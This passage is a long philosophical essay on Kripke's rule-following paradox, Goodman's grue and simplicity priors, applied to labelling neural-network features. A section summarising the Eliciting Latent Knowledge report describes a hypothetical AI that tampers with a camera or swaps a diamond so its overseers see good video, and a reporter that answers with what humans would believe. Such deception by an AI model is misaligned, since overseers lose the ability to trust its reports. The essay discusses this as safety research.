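A network with fixed weights escapes much of the objection. An image network that takes pictures of one size has a finite number of possible inputs, and the weights fix a feature's activation for each. None of these pictures is too large or takes too long for it to process. A concept that differs from "dog" only on pictures the network can't accept is therefore not a rival, as long as the question concerns only pictures it can accept. The objection still holds outside that range, since "dog" also applies to dogs that nobody will photograph, and "plus" to numbers too long for a language model's input. Engineers can run some networks on longer inputs without changing the weights, which is more like moving Blackburn's glass than enlarging a brain. But this guarantees only that the network will produce an output, not that the output will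 be the sum.

Even a complete set of dispositions does not create a standard of correctness. Kripke imagines a person who has attached no function to the sign "\*" and who, when asked to apply it to two numbers, blurts out whatever comes to mind. If determinism is true, there is exactly one answer she would give for each pair, just as there is for "+". Yet none of her answers for "\*" is right or wrong. Similarly, a unit in a network with random weights has an exact activation for every picture before training, and nobody would call any of those activations an error.

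### Dispositions to make mistakes

People are also disposed to get sums wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is Smith, who always forgets to carry and answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. We want to say that he means plus and makes mistakes. But if his dispositions determine what he means, he means a function that leaves out carrying, and 28 is the correct answer. Appealing to his willingness to accept corrections doesn't solve this. As Millikan notes, people sometimes "correct" a right answer into a wrong one or accept a bad correction from others.

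Warren tries to identify which of a speaker's dispositions determine what she means. According to *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content* (Berg, 2025), he sets three conditions. The situation must be normal, so that nothing interferes with the speaker's general mental functioning. She must give the same answer in the overwhelming majority of such situations, and the share of other answers must approach zero as she makes more independent attempts. To explain why alcohol counts as interference and oxygen does not, Warren refers to the conditions in which human mental capacities evolved and developed.

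The philosopher Andrea Guardo objects that a drunk or tired speaker has dispositions too, and that the dispositionalist needs a reason to privilege the sober ones. The dispositionalist cannot reply that she gets the sums right when she is sober, because that assumes she means plus, which is what the account was supposed to explain. Berg adds a quus-like rule to challenge the condition about repeated attempts. A speaker following this rule quadds on prime-numbered attempts (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) and adds on all others. Primes become rarer as numbers grow, falling from 25 per cent of the first 100 numbers to less than 8 per cent of the first million. Someone who always answers 68 + 57 with 125 therefore departs from this rule on a share of attempts that shrinks towards zero, so the condition does not exclude the hypothesis that she meant the rule and made mistakes on the prime-numbered attempts.

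These conditions help even less with a network. They work well for filtering out occasional errors, such as those a person makes when tired, but a network with fixed weights gives the same activation to the same picture every time, apart from tiny rounding differences between computers. Its errors therefore all recur, like Smith's. If a feature activates on a photograph of a wolf, repeating the test can't show that the activation was a slip. Warren's condition about interference would cover a hardware fault, or a researcher who artificially raises an activation. But a clear photograph of a wolf doesn't interfere with anything, and only someone who already thinks the feature stands for dogs has a reason to exclude it.

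### Machines, simplicity and naturalness

Kripke also rejected the proposal that a person means plus because she has a mechanism that embodies addition, as a calculator does. He replied that a real machine handles only finitely many numbers and can break. If its wires melt, it may print 5 for 68 + 57. People call this a malfunction because the designer intended the machine to add. If the designer had instead counted on the wires melting, the machine would be working as intended. The physical device is the same in both cases, so the standard for correct operation comes from the designer.

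The reply is stronger for networks, whose developers never write the rule. An image classifier, a network that assigns pictures to categories, has a standard for its output because somebody decided that it should output "dog" for dogs. But nobody decided what a feature in the middle of the network should respond to. Tracing the mechanism can show how a wolf picture activates the feature, perhaps through earlier features for snouts and pointed ears. If dog pictures activate it through the same earlier features, the mechanism is the same for both. If wolf pictures activate it by another route, the researcher still needs a reason to call one of the routes faulty.

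Kripke thought that choosing plus because it is simpler than quus misunderstands the problem. Simplicity can help someone choose between hypotheses only once she knows what they claim. "She meant plus" and "she meant quus" are rival hypotheses only if her meaning plus would consist in something, and the sceptic is asking what that is. Crispin Wright, a British philosopher, adds that people usually just know what they mean, rather than working it out by choosing the simplest theory of their own past behaviour. Wright's point has little force for a feature, because nobody supposes that a feature knows its own meaning, but Kripke's point does apply. If "this feature stands for dogs" is a claim about which pictures activate the feature, a researcher can test it and has less need of simplicity. If it is a claim about which activations are correct, she has to know what would make it true before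 she can ask whether the simplest version is likely.

David Lewis's appeal to naturalness would explain what makes it true that a speaker means plus, because on his view naturalness helps to determine meaning and isn't just a clue to it. Lewis thought adding was more natural than quadding, and wrote that "quadding is worse by a disjunction". Boghossian doubts that one notion of naturalness can cover both mathematical functions and the properties that appear in laws of nature. Another objection is that the account leaves too little of the meaning up to the speaker, because it depends on the structure of the world. This objection has little force for a neural feature, which has no intentions to override. But "dog or wolf" may be at least as natural as "dog", so naturalness may not settle which of the two a feature means.

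### What a mechanism is for

Millikan looks for the standard in purposes. A heart that stops has failed, because hearts are for pumping blood. Their purpose is pumping rather than making a thumping sound because pumping helped earlier animals with hearts survive and reproduce. So something can have a purpose that nobody intended.

Her main example is the male hoverfly, which hovers in one spot and darts after passing females, and also after pebbles and distant birds. He turns onto a course that will intercept the target rather than heading straight at it. Females are all about the same size and cruise at about 8 metres per second, so he can find this course from the image on his retina alone. He takes the angle of the image from the centre of his view, subtracts a tenth of the image's angular speed, and adds or subtracts 180 degrees. For an image 60 degrees off centre that is moving at 100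 degrees per second, $60 - 10 - 180 = -130$, which is a turn of 130 degrees.

Suppose that no female ever crossed a male's view at between 500 and 510 degrees per second in one particular direction. All the successful chases then also fit the "quoverfly rule", which is the same except that the male stays put at those speeds. Millikan says that following this rule is not one of the male's purposes, because the exception played no part in any ancestor's success. Similarly, a red coat lined with fur keeps its wearer warm because of the fur, not the colour. Even if all male hoverflies had a blind spot at exactly those speeds, a male who stayed put there would be failing at his purpose. So Millikan's account provides what Kripke asked for, a standard that can differ from both the past record and every normal fly's dispositions.

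She also considers an "overkill rule" under which the male chases anything that covers about half a degree of his retina. The rule fits everything he does, but chasing birds never produced offspring, so his purpose is to catch females, and he fails when he chases a bird. A "dog" feature activating on a wolf looks like a very similar failure.

Her solution depends on two assumptions that the sceptic might question. The first is that the quoverfly rule, with its exception, is objectively more complicated than the ordinary rule. Millikan says that she assumes a distinction between natural properties and grue-like ones, and that she isn't trying to solve Goodman's problem. The second is that her account of hoverflies extends to arithmetic, even though no one's ancestors survived because they meant plus rather than quus when adding huge numbers. Millikan answers that animals can acquire new purposes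 by learning. A rat that falls ill after eating soap will avoid anything that tastes of soap. This becomes one of its purposes even if no rat has ever eaten soap before, because evolution built the mechanism that learns from illness. In the same way, she thinks, people's general capacity for forming concepts produces the meaning plus when they receive ordinary schooling. She leaves it to psychologists to explain how, which is a gap in her solution, because that explanation has to show why people come to mean plus rather than quus.

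### The community's answer

In his own answer, Kripke accepts that no fact about an isolated person makes her mean plus, and asks instead when other people are entitled to say that she does. They may say that Jones means addition if his answers agree with theirs often enough, especially in simple cases, and if his wrong answers look like slips in a shared procedure. Answering 5 to 68 + 57 would not look like such a slip. The practice is useful because a customer who wants five apples needs a grocer who counts as she does. Children join it by having their answers corrected.

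Wright (1984) argues that the community ultimately fares no better than the lone speaker. Its members together have still added only finitely many numbers, and they may share a mistake. If everybody forgot to carry, then on a simple version of the community view, 28 would be the right answer to 19 + 19. Boghossian and others object that the community view undermines itself. If there are no facts about whether anybody follows a rule, there is no fact about whether people follow the community's rule for saying that Jones means addition. Millikan objects that being wrong is different from failing to conform. Somebody who moves chess pieces by private rules isn't playing chess badly, and somebody who knows the rules perfectly can still lose. *A Kripkensteinian Dispositionalism* proposes giving up correctness altogether and explaining communication by agreement in people's dispositions or, for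 a person alone, by the stability of that person's dispositions.

The community's answer works best for the words that a network produces. *Machines of Meaning* (Nunes and Antunes, 2024) defines a symbol as the rendering of a social norm, and holds that a machine would have to learn a symbol's meaning from its use among other symbol users. On a view like this, a language model that writes "68 + 57 = 5" is wrong because the people who use those signs would correct it, whatever its weights are. But a feature is not a word in any community's language, and the only people who discuss it are the researchers who labelled it.

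If researchers agree to call a feature "dog", its activation on a wolf is an error by the standard of that label. That is enough for some purposes, since someone using the feature to find dog photographs can count its false alarms without a theory of meaning. But the label was also meant to describe what the feature stands for, and if every mismatch counts as the feature's error, no evidence could show that the label is wrong. Anthropic's filter for "uninteresting" activations comes close to this, since it gave the researchers no independent reason to think those activations were mistakes.

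### Three wolves and a "dog" feature

Suppose the researcher who labelled a feature "dog" searches a larger collection and finds three photographs of wolves that activate it as strongly as most dogs do. The label could be right and the three activations errors, or the feature could stand for "dog or wolf". She should first try more wolves. If 990 out of 1,000 activate the feature, "dog" is a poor description of what it responds to. If only the original three do, she can look for something they share, such as a collar or a pose. Either way, she learns more about what the feature responds to, but not whether the activations are errors, since a feature for dogs might mistakenly activate on nearly all wolves.

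The disjunction problem, which the American philosopher Jerry Fodor made well known in the 1980s, arises for theories on which a symbol in the mind means whatever causes it. On a dark evening, a wolf may cause someone to think "dog". Under such a theory, the thought means "dog, or wolf on a dark evening", so the person hasn't made a mistake. This reasoning would turn every error into a correct application of a wider concept. Kripke raises the same objection about mistakes against theories that base meaning on dispositions rather than causes.

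Fodor's solution was that wolves cause "dog" thoughts only because dogs do. If dogs stopped causing these thoughts, wolves would also stop, but if wolves stopped causing them because people had learned to recognise wolves in the dark, dogs would still cause them. He called this *asymmetric dependence*.

A researcher can test Fodor's theory on a network by changing the weights. Suppose the "dog" feature takes input from earlier features for snouts, fur and pointed ears. If she cuts those connections, neither dogs nor wolves activate it. If she instead adds a negative connection from a feature that responds to wolves' facial markings, wolves stop activating it and dogs still do, as Fodor's theory requires. But she could also add a negative connection from a feature that responds to markings found only on dogs, and then dogs would stop activating it and wolves still would. The direction of the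 dependence is therefore determined by which edit she chooses. Fodor would need a reason to treat one edit as the relevant one, and the weights don't provide it when dogs and wolves activate the feature through the same connections.

### Training history as the standard

Training is the closest thing in a network to the history Millikan relies on. It repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce errors, so a feature's present connections exist partly because of what the feature did on earlier examples. One could then call an activation correct if it is of the kind that helped reduce those errors, and mistaken otherwise.

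This settles some cases. Suppose the training set contained thousands of wolves labeled "wolf", and the feature's only effect on the output is to raise the score for "dog". Then every activation on a wolf made a wrong answer more likely, and training pushed against it. If three wolves still activate the feature, those activations are errors that training failed to remove, like the hoverfly's chases after birds.

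The verdict changes if later layers use the feature differently. Let $f$ be 1 for dogs and wolves and 0 for everything else. Let $g$ be 1 when there is snow in the picture and 0 otherwise, and suppose that the wolves in the training set usually appear in snow and the dogs on grass. The network could compute

$$\text{dog score} = f - g, \qquad \text{wolf score} = f + g - 1.$$

A dog on grass gets a dog score of 1 and a wolf score of 0, and a wolf in snow gets a dog score of 0 and a wolf score of 1. If $f$ stopped responding to wolves, the wolf in snow would get a wolf score of 0, the same as an empty snowfield. The response to wolves is part of what made the feature useful, so its history supports the reading "dog or wolf". A researcher who looked only at the pictures that activate $f$ could not tell this network from one in which the responses to wolves are errors, because the difference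 lies in what the later layers do with the feature.

Training signals can also be wrong. Suppose the people who prepared the training set mistook three wolves for huskies and labelled them "dog". Training then rewarded the feature for activating on those pictures. The activations are correct by the standard of the training signal but errors by the standard of what the developers wanted. Millikan's rat can be in the same position. If it eats harmless soap and then falls ill from an unrelated infection, it acquires the purpose of avoiding soap. Avoiding soap is then what its learning mechanism requires, but it does not help the rat avoid poison, which is the purpose for which that mechanism evolved. Both standards are genuine on Millikan's account, so whether something is an error depends on which standard is meant.

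Many features have no "dog" label in their training history. A language model learns mainly by predicting the next word, and a feature that responds to passages about both wolves and dogs may help it predict "howl" or "pack" in either. A sparse autoencoder is trained separately, and its features succeed if they help to reconstruct the first network's activations. By that standard, an activation on a wolf is correct whenever it improves the reconstruction, whether or not it has anything to do with dogs.

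If correctness depends on history, nobody could judge it from the weights alone, however well they understood the mechanism, which an auditor may find awkward. Two networks could have identical weights even though only one was trained on labelled wolves. They would give the same activation for every picture, but the same response to a wolf could count as an error in one and not in the other. Philosophers who share Millikan's view accept this, much as they accept that an exact copy of a heart, assembled by chance a minute ago, would not yet have a function.

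The hardest case is a training set with no wolves in it. In 1981 the American philosopher Fred Dretske proposed that a symbol gets its meaning during a learning period, when a teacher ensures that only the right things trigger it, and that mistakes become possible afterwards. Fodor objected that a wolf would have triggered the "dog" symbol during the learning period too. The learner was disposed all along to respond to dogs or wolves, and it was an accident that no wolves appeared. The same objection applies to a feature that had no wolves in its training data and activates on the first wolf in its input.

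Millikan can answer that the feature helped because it responded to dogs, and that "or wolf" adds nothing to the explanation, just as the redness of the coat adds nothing. This answer works against rivals that include an unneeded clause, but less well against "member of the dog family", which covers dogs and wolves without an "or". Every dog in the training set belonged to the dog family, so activating on members of that family would explain the feature's success equally well. The labellers would have called a wolf a wolf, which is a reason to prefer "dog" if their intentions count. The training record alone does not favour either explanation, and which one has an unneeded clause depends on whether one starts from "dog" or from "member of the dog family".

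## Theorems about preferring the simpler concept

Millikan's answer to Kripke assumed that one rule can be objectively more complicated than another. Anyone who dismisses "dog or wolf" as "dog" plus an unneeded clause assumes the same. *Description length*, the number of bits needed to write a hypothesis in a chosen language, makes such claims exact. Mathematicians can use it to work out how far a preference for simplicity settles the choice between rival hypotheses, and how far the result depends on the language.

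### Why a learner needs a preference

In the toy case with 20 yes/no questions, half of the extensions that fit the teacher's marks include any given unmarked case. If the teacher is equally likely to have any possible extension in mind, a learner's guess about an unmarked case has a 50 per cent chance of being right, whatever the marks were and however the learner used them. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proves the general result. If all ways of sorting cases into $n$ categories are equally likely, every learner gets on average $(n-1)/n$ of the unseen cases wrong, which is 90 per cent for ten categories. Computer scientists call results of this kind *no-free-lunch theorems*. On this assumption, a learner that finds the pattern in its examples does no better on average than one that finds the pattern and then guesses the opposite.

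The obvious reply is that real problems are not all equally likely. Lattimore and Hutter point out that if they were, a thousand years of blue skies would give no reason to expect a blue sky rather than a green one tomorrow. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, used real data to test the assumption that all problems are equally likely. The chance that any program could shorten a random list of labels by 100 bits or more is at most $2^{-99}$, less than one in $10^{29}$. The researchers trained networks on image and tabular datasets, then used each network to encode the labels, counting the bits for the program, the compressed weights and the corrections needed where the network predicted badly. For most of the datasets, the total was much smaller than a plain list of the labels would need, so those labels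 were almost certainly not random.

This is good evidence that the world has patterns, but labels that follow a grue-like rule compress nearly as well as labels that follow the ordinary one. Goldblum and colleagues also argue that neural networks favour simple functions, which is an empirical question.

Another no-free-lunch theorem makes no assumption about which problems are likely. For every learner, there is a task that it will probably do badly and another learner would do perfectly. A learner that succeeds therefore does so partly because of its *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes it prefer some of the concepts that fit its data over others. The same bias would make it fail on other tasks. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) compares this with a common view among philosophers who treat beliefs as probabilities. They hold that a person's starting probabilities express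 assumptions that suit only some circumstances, and that nobody can justify these assumptions absolutely.

### Weighing hypotheses by their length

A *simplicity prior* is a rule that gives simpler hypotheses a higher starting probability. The usual version gives a hypothesis a weight of

$$w = 2^{-K},$$

where $K$ is the length in bits of its shortest description. To see where this comes from, imagine that somebody writes hypotheses by tossing a coin for each bit. The chance of producing one particular 30-bit description is $2^{-30}$. If no complete description is also the beginning of a longer one, the weights of all the hypotheses add up to at most 1, as probabilities must.

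Take a language in which "green" is a basic word. Suppose, for illustration, that "all emeralds are green" takes 30 bits and "all emeralds are grue" takes 55, because the second sentence has to spell out the date and the colour blue. The prior odds, which compare the hypotheses before any evidence, are

$$\frac{2^{-30}}{2^{-55}} = 2^{25} = 33{,}554{,}432,$$

or about 34 million to one in favour of green. The size of this number is partly a convention. As the short guide *Algorithmic Information Theory* explains, Occam's razor, the maxim that one should choose the simplest explanation that fits, allows any weight that falls as $K$ rises. A weight of $4^{-K}$ would make the odds about 1,100 trillion to one.

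Bayes' rule shows how evidence $E$ changes the odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{green} \mid E)}{P(\text{grue} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{green})}{P(\text{grue})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{green})}{P(E \mid \text{grue})}.$$

Suppose that an observer misjudges the colour of one stone in 100. If she examines an emerald before 2036, both hypotheses give a probability of 0.99 that it will look green to her. The last fraction is therefore $0.99/0.99 = 1$, and the odds stay at 34 million to one however many such emeralds she examines. The same holds for any evidence that both hypotheses predict equally well, so until 2036 the whole preference for green over grue comes from the prior.

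After 2036, evidence can outweigh the preference for green. An emerald first examined then has a 0.99 probability of looking blue on the grue hypothesis and 0.01 on the green one, so each one that looks blue divides the odds in favor of green by 99. After three in a row, green would still be ahead by about 35 to one. A fourth would put grue ahead by almost three to one.

The odds of 34 million to one also compare green with only one rival. Suppose that 15 of the 25 extra bits pick a date from the next 32,768 days, about 90 years, that 5 bits pick one of 32 alternatives such as blue or round, and that the other 5 say how the parts fit together. There are then $2^{20}$ rivals of 55 bits each, with a combined weight of $2^{-35}$, so the odds for green against all of them together are only 32 to one. Observing green emeralds improves these odds over time, because each date that passes eliminates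 the rivals that mention it. Similarly, a researcher might have strong grounds for preferring "dog" to "dog or this particular mop" but much weaker ones for preferring it to "dog or something else I haven't tried".

### Changing the language

A grue speaker can do the same calculation. In a language with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words, "all emeralds are grue" takes 30 bits. "All emeralds are green" takes 55, because it has to be written as "all emeralds are grue if examined before 2036 and bleen otherwise". The prior odds are therefore 34 million to one in favour of grue. Both speakers have examined the same emeralds and apply Bayes' rule correctly, but nothing they find before 2036 will bring them closer to agreement.

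A defender of simplicity can hope that languages differ less than this example suggests. The standard way to make description length less dependent on the choice of language is *Kolmogorov complexity*. Fix a programming language $P$ that is universal, meaning that a programmer can use it to write any computation, including an interpreter that runs programs in another language. The Kolmogorov complexity $K_P(x)$ of a string of symbols $x$ is the length of the shortest program in $P$ that outputs $x$. A string of a million ones has a very short program, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly needs about a million bits. The *invariance theorem* states that for any two universal languages $P$ and $Q$ there is a constant $c$ such that

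$$|K_P(x) - K_Q(x)| \le c \quad \text{for every } x.$$

To prove this, we write an interpreter for $Q$ in the language $P$ and put it in front of the shortest $Q$ program for $x$. This gives a $P$ program for $x$ that is longer only by the length of the interpreter, which does not depend on $x$. The same construction works with $P$ and $Q$ swapped. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) therefore describes Kolmogorov complexity as nearly independent of the language.

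"Nearly" is accurate for long strings. If $c$ is 1,000 bits, the million coin tosses are far more complex than the million ones in every language. Two languages must rank a pair of hypotheses in the same order if the gap between them in either language is more than $2c$, because each of the two lengths can shift by at most $c$. The gap between green and grue is 25 bits. Changing from the English speaker's language to the grue speaker's changes the length of each hypothesis by 25 bits, so $c$ is at least 25. The theorem therefore guarantees the same order only for gaps above 50 bits, and allows the two languages to rank green and grue in opposite orders.

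The theorem also doesn't limit how large $c$ can be. Anyone can take an ordinary universal language and add a rule that a program starting with 0 prints "all emeralds are grue" and stops, while a program starting with 1 runs the rest as usual. The new language is still universal. The grue hypothesis now takes 1 bit and green takes 31, so the prior odds in favour of grue are $2^{30}$ to 1, or about a billion to one. The rule looks like cheating, but explaining why requires a reason to prefer some languages to others, and the theorem doesn't provide one.

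### What a wrong language costs

The theorem is more useful to someone who can keep learning. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed predicting with a weighted mixture of all computable hypotheses, giving the shorter ones more weight. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) claims that this solves the problem of inductive inference. Part of the case for this claim is a guarantee that Sterkenburg proves in a few lines. Suppose a predictor who gives probability $p$ to what then happens loses $-\log_2 p$ bits, so she loses nothing if she was certain and right, and 1 bit if she gave it probability 1/2. Whatever happens, a mixture loses at most $-\log_2 w$ bits more in total than any hypothesis it includes with weight $w$. With the simplicity prior, this bound is the length of the hypothesis in bits.

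If all emeralds are green, the English speaker's guarantee is therefore 30 bits and the grue speaker's is 55. Suppose the grue speaker's mixture contains only these two hypotheses and she never misjudges a colour. She predicts every emerald perfectly until 2036. She then gives the first new emerald a one in 34 million chance of being green, and loses 25 bits when it is. That emerald refutes the grue hypothesis, so her vocabulary causes no further errors.

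Once trained, a neural network is in a worse position, because nobody tells it the right answer after each prediction and its weights no longer change. Lattimore and Hutter note that Solomonoff's guarantee requires the true answer after every guess, and that it limits the total number of errors without indicating when they will occur. If a network's training data contained no wolves, and its design made the concept "dog or wolf" shorter to express than "dog", it could treat every later wolf as a dog and never correct the mistake.

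No program can compute Solomonoff's predictions exactly. In 1963 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that for every computable predictor there is a sequence that a simple program can generate but the predictor never learns. At each step, the next symbol in the sequence is whichever one the predictor considered no more likely than the other. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) uses this result against the usual defence of Solomonoff's proposal. Supporters answer the worry about language by saying that different choices converge in the long run, and the worry about computability by saying that practical methods can approximate the ideal. But no computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour as the ideal, so they can't give both answers at once.

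### Grue as a small-problem effect

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) accepts that vocabulary could matter for predicting the colour of emeralds, but thinks it matters less and less as learning problems grow. Complexity theorists study how the resources needed to solve a problem increase with its size, and they usually ignore fixed overheads. Aaronson suggests treating description length the same way. Someone who needs "green" 1,000 times in a theory, but only has "grue" and "bleen", can define it once in 25 bits and reuse the definition. A theory that takes 10,000 bits in English then takes 10,025 in the grue language. The exception is a language that lacks some means of expression. To someone who has never heard of differential equations, Newton's mechanics might be a huge table of precomputed results.

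In the toy case with 20 questions, naming one case takes 20 bits, so a concept that differs from the teacher's on 1,000 arbitrary cases takes about 20,000 more bits to describe. A change of vocabulary that saves 25 bits, or even 5,000, cannot make up for that. A typical extension disagrees with the teacher's on about 524,000 cases, so a preference for short descriptions removes nearly all the nonsensical rivals in any language not specially designed to favour them.

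Making the theories longer doesn't help to choose between green and grue. If a 10,000-bit theory is rewritten with "grue" in place of "green" throughout, the two versions still differ by 25 bits. The green version is shorter for an English speaker and the grue version is shorter for a grue speaker, and the odds depend on that difference, however long the theories are. Feature labels have the same problem, because a label is only a few words long. Whether "dog" or "member of the dog family" is shorter depends on the vocabulary, and the gap is only a handful of bits either way.

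Aaronson doesn't claim to have solved the riddle. He thinks grue goes "against the grain of the world", as would a programming language that offered some odd formula in place of multiplication. The remaining puzzle, he thinks, is why the world has the grain it does, which no analysis of language alone will explain.

### Counting only what people can measure

Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, tries to remove the dependence on language by adding a constraint from measurement. He starts from a trick more general than grue, which is to define a quantity $\Xi$ that is zero exactly when all the laws of some theory hold. The whole theory, however complicated, can then be written as $\Xi = 0$. So counting symbols is useless as a measure of simplicity unless something limits which quantities a theory may take as basic.

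He limits basic quantities to those that people can measure directly, and he requires a single direct measurement to give a value with a convex range of error, meaning one without gaps. A thermometer may read 20 degrees, give or take 1, but no single reading of a room's temperature is "either 20 or 30 degrees, give or take 1". He borrows Gärdenfors's idea of convex concepts but applies it only to the small region of error around a measurement.

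Suppose someone examines a new emerald around midnight at the start of 2036, using a clock that may be wrong by up to a minute. In terms of colour and time, the result is a single box (green, within a minute of midnight). In terms of grue and bleen, the box splits in two, because the stone is grue if the clock was fast and bleen if it was slow. Scorzato concludes that people can measure grue only indirectly, with a colour meter and a clock. A description of the emeralds that uses grue must therefore include its definition, which makes it more complex than one that uses green. He defines a theory's complexity as the length of its shortest version, counting only versions that are logically equivalent to it and predict the same measurements with the same precision. This rules out $\Xi = 0$ as a version of most theories, because nobody can measure $\Xi$ directly.

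Someone could object that an instrument might detect grue directly. Scorzato replies that the instrument would either have to give wider error ranges around midnight, making the theory less accurate, or rely on a new observable quantity, making the theory more complex. The theory would still need ordinary colour to describe other objects that stay green through 2036.

This gives a real asymmetry between green and grue, but it relies on facts about instruments that scientists learned by projecting ordinary predicates. Scorzato accepts this kind of limit. He wants to identify the assumptions scientists make when they choose theories, and says he doesn't explain why their choices must be right. A second problem is that a theory's length still depends on the notation it is written in. A grue speaker could measure colour and time like everybody else, but use a language with a basic connective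 that means "until 2036, and from then on". Scorzato counts the rules of logic among a theory's assumptions, so the rule for this connective would add to the length. But the speaker would have to write that rule in some notation too, and a convex range of error doesn't determine which one.

For a "dog" feature, Scorzato's proposal does not rule out important rival labels such as "dog or wolf". An image network's basic measurements are pixel brightness values, which have ordinary error ranges whether the picture shows a dog or a wolf. Neither "dog" nor "dog or wolf" is a direct measurement, so both need definitions in terms of pixels, and it isn't obvious which definition is shorter. Scorzato advises discarding the more complex of two equally accurate theories only if the difference in complexity is larger than the uncertainty in estimating it, so a researcher should usually keep both labels.

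### Whether Occam's razor answers Goodman

Some people think Goodman's riddle has an easy answer, because "All emeralds are grue" is needlessly complicated and a sensible person prefers the simpler hypothesis. Deng and Varzi (2019), in *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness*, describe this as the answer given by learning theory, the mathematics behind machine learning. It works well in practice because people share a language in which green is simple, and because the preference rules out a vast number of useless hypotheses whichever ordinary language they use.

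Goodman objected that what counts as simple depends on the language, and the invariance theorem does not remove that dependence for short hypotheses. Deng and Varzi object that the razor treats the simplest hypothesis as the one most likely to be true, which would be a problem even if everybody agreed on the language. In one of their examples, a company trains a hiring program on 20 years of biased decisions and may get the rule that women perform worse. This example is weaker because the records show whom the company hired, not who performed well, so a complicated rule fitted to them would be wrong too. Their better example is a program that seemed to recognise criminals from portraits. According to a rebuttal, it had only detected who was frowning. "Criminal" and "frowning" were rival concepts that agreed well enough on the portraits, and a frown is much easier to describe.

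Lattimore and Hutter give a cleaner example, in which all the labels are correct. The cases are the 16 strings of four binary digits, from 0000 to 1111, and the label is the first digit. A learner sees the first eight strings, which all start with 0 and so have the label 0. The simplest rule that fits is "always 0", which is wrong on all eight remaining strings and so does worse than random guessing would. The cause is the one-sided sample. If a coin toss had decided which strings the learner saw, the simplest rule that fit them would very probably have been right. (With only 16 strings, the choice of language could change this, so Lattimore and Hutter recommend imagining more than 1,000.) A researcher who has tested a feature only on pictures of dogs on leads is in a similar position.

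### Two ways to report on a diamond

A better sample would have fixed the problem in the binary string example. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the AI safety group Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical case where the people in charge can't get a better sample. An AI system guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the security camera will show afterwards. The system then chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look just as good.

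The predictor may well represent the tampering internally, since it has to predict what the camera will show. So the researchers propose adding a *reporter*, a component that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train it on cases where they are sure of the answer, and hope it also answers correctly in cases they can't judge.

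Two different reporters would pass this training. The *direct translator* finds the parts of the predictor's activity that represent where the diamond is and converts them into an answer. The *human simulator* takes the actions and the predicted video and predicts what a person who saw them would believe. As long as the people who label the easy cases make no mistakes, both reporters give the same answers on those cases and so have the same training error. They disagree when the camera shows a diamond that is no longer there, because the translator answers no and the simulator answers yes. Here the rival concepts are "the diamond is there" and "a person would believe that the diamond is there", which agree on the training cases.

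The translator seems simpler than the simulator, but it may not stay simpler as the predictor grows. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the world, but its length depends only on that model, so it stays the same however large the predictor becomes. The translator needs only a kind of dictionary from the predictor's variables to a few human concepts, but that dictionary can get longer. If the predictor represents the room as solid objects, the diamond is easy to find. If it represents molecules, atoms or fields, the translation takes more steps.

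Suppose the simulator takes 10 million bits and the translator takes one bit for every 100 variables in the predictor. With 100 million variables, the translator takes 1 million bits and the simplicity prior strongly favours it. The two are equally long at a billion variables. With 10 billion, the translator takes 100 million bits, and the prior favours the simulator by $2^{90{,}000{,}000}$ to one. Training cases on which the two reporters agree can't change those odds, just as emeralds examined before 2036 can't change the odds between green and grue. If the labellers make a mistake, the odds shift further towards the simulator, because it predicts the mistake.

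Here the simpler reporter is the wrong one, and the gap in simplicity is too large for any ordinary change of language to reverse. In the emerald example, the gap was small enough that a change of vocabulary could reverse it.

Christiano and colleagues present this as a possible failure, not a forecast. They look for training methods that would work even in the worst case, so they reject a method after finding one plausible counterexample. They call the example with layers of physics not particularly realistic, and note that it can't continue forever because the physical world has finite complexity. One can also argue that a translator never needs to be much longer than the predictor and the human model combined, because the predictor must already use the relevant fact to make its predictions. But this limit grows with the predictor, and even a translator a thousandth as long as the predictor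 would eventually be longer than the simulator.

Christiano and his colleagues also considered penalising computing time instead of length. This could favour the translator, which can reuse work the predictor has already done, while the simulator has to reason through the human model for every question. They found this more promising, but the simulator could still be favoured if the training questions never required difficult reasoning. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 per cent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 per cent.

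The Alignment Research Center later offered prizes for new proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict, or change when the predictor's internal state changes. This is meant to favor a translator, whose answers depend on that state, over a simulator, whose answers depend only on the actions and the video. The counterexample is a simulator that uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers. It works out which situations a person would consider possible after watching the video, picks one at random and describes it. Its answers vary as much as required, and it is much simpler and faster than the translator wherever the ordinary simulator is.

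EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, writes on its project page *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that researchers still have no surefire way to find out what a trained system believes, and that the most common approach is some variation on asking the model. But a translator and a simulator would give the same reply to every question whose answer people can check.

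## Theorems about what more data can settle

The English speaker and the grue speaker can't agree on which hypothesis is simpler, but both can use a theorem about short hypotheses. The theorem bounds how often a short hypothesis that fits the examples will be wrong about further cases from the same source. It applies whether or not the hypothesis is true.

### A guarantee for cases of the same kind

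Suppose that somebody draws $m$ examples independently and at random from some source, and let $\delta$ be the risk of an unlucky draw that she is willing to accept. The *Occam bound* states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every hypothesis that fits all the examples errs on at most a fraction

$$\varepsilon = \frac{K \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}$$

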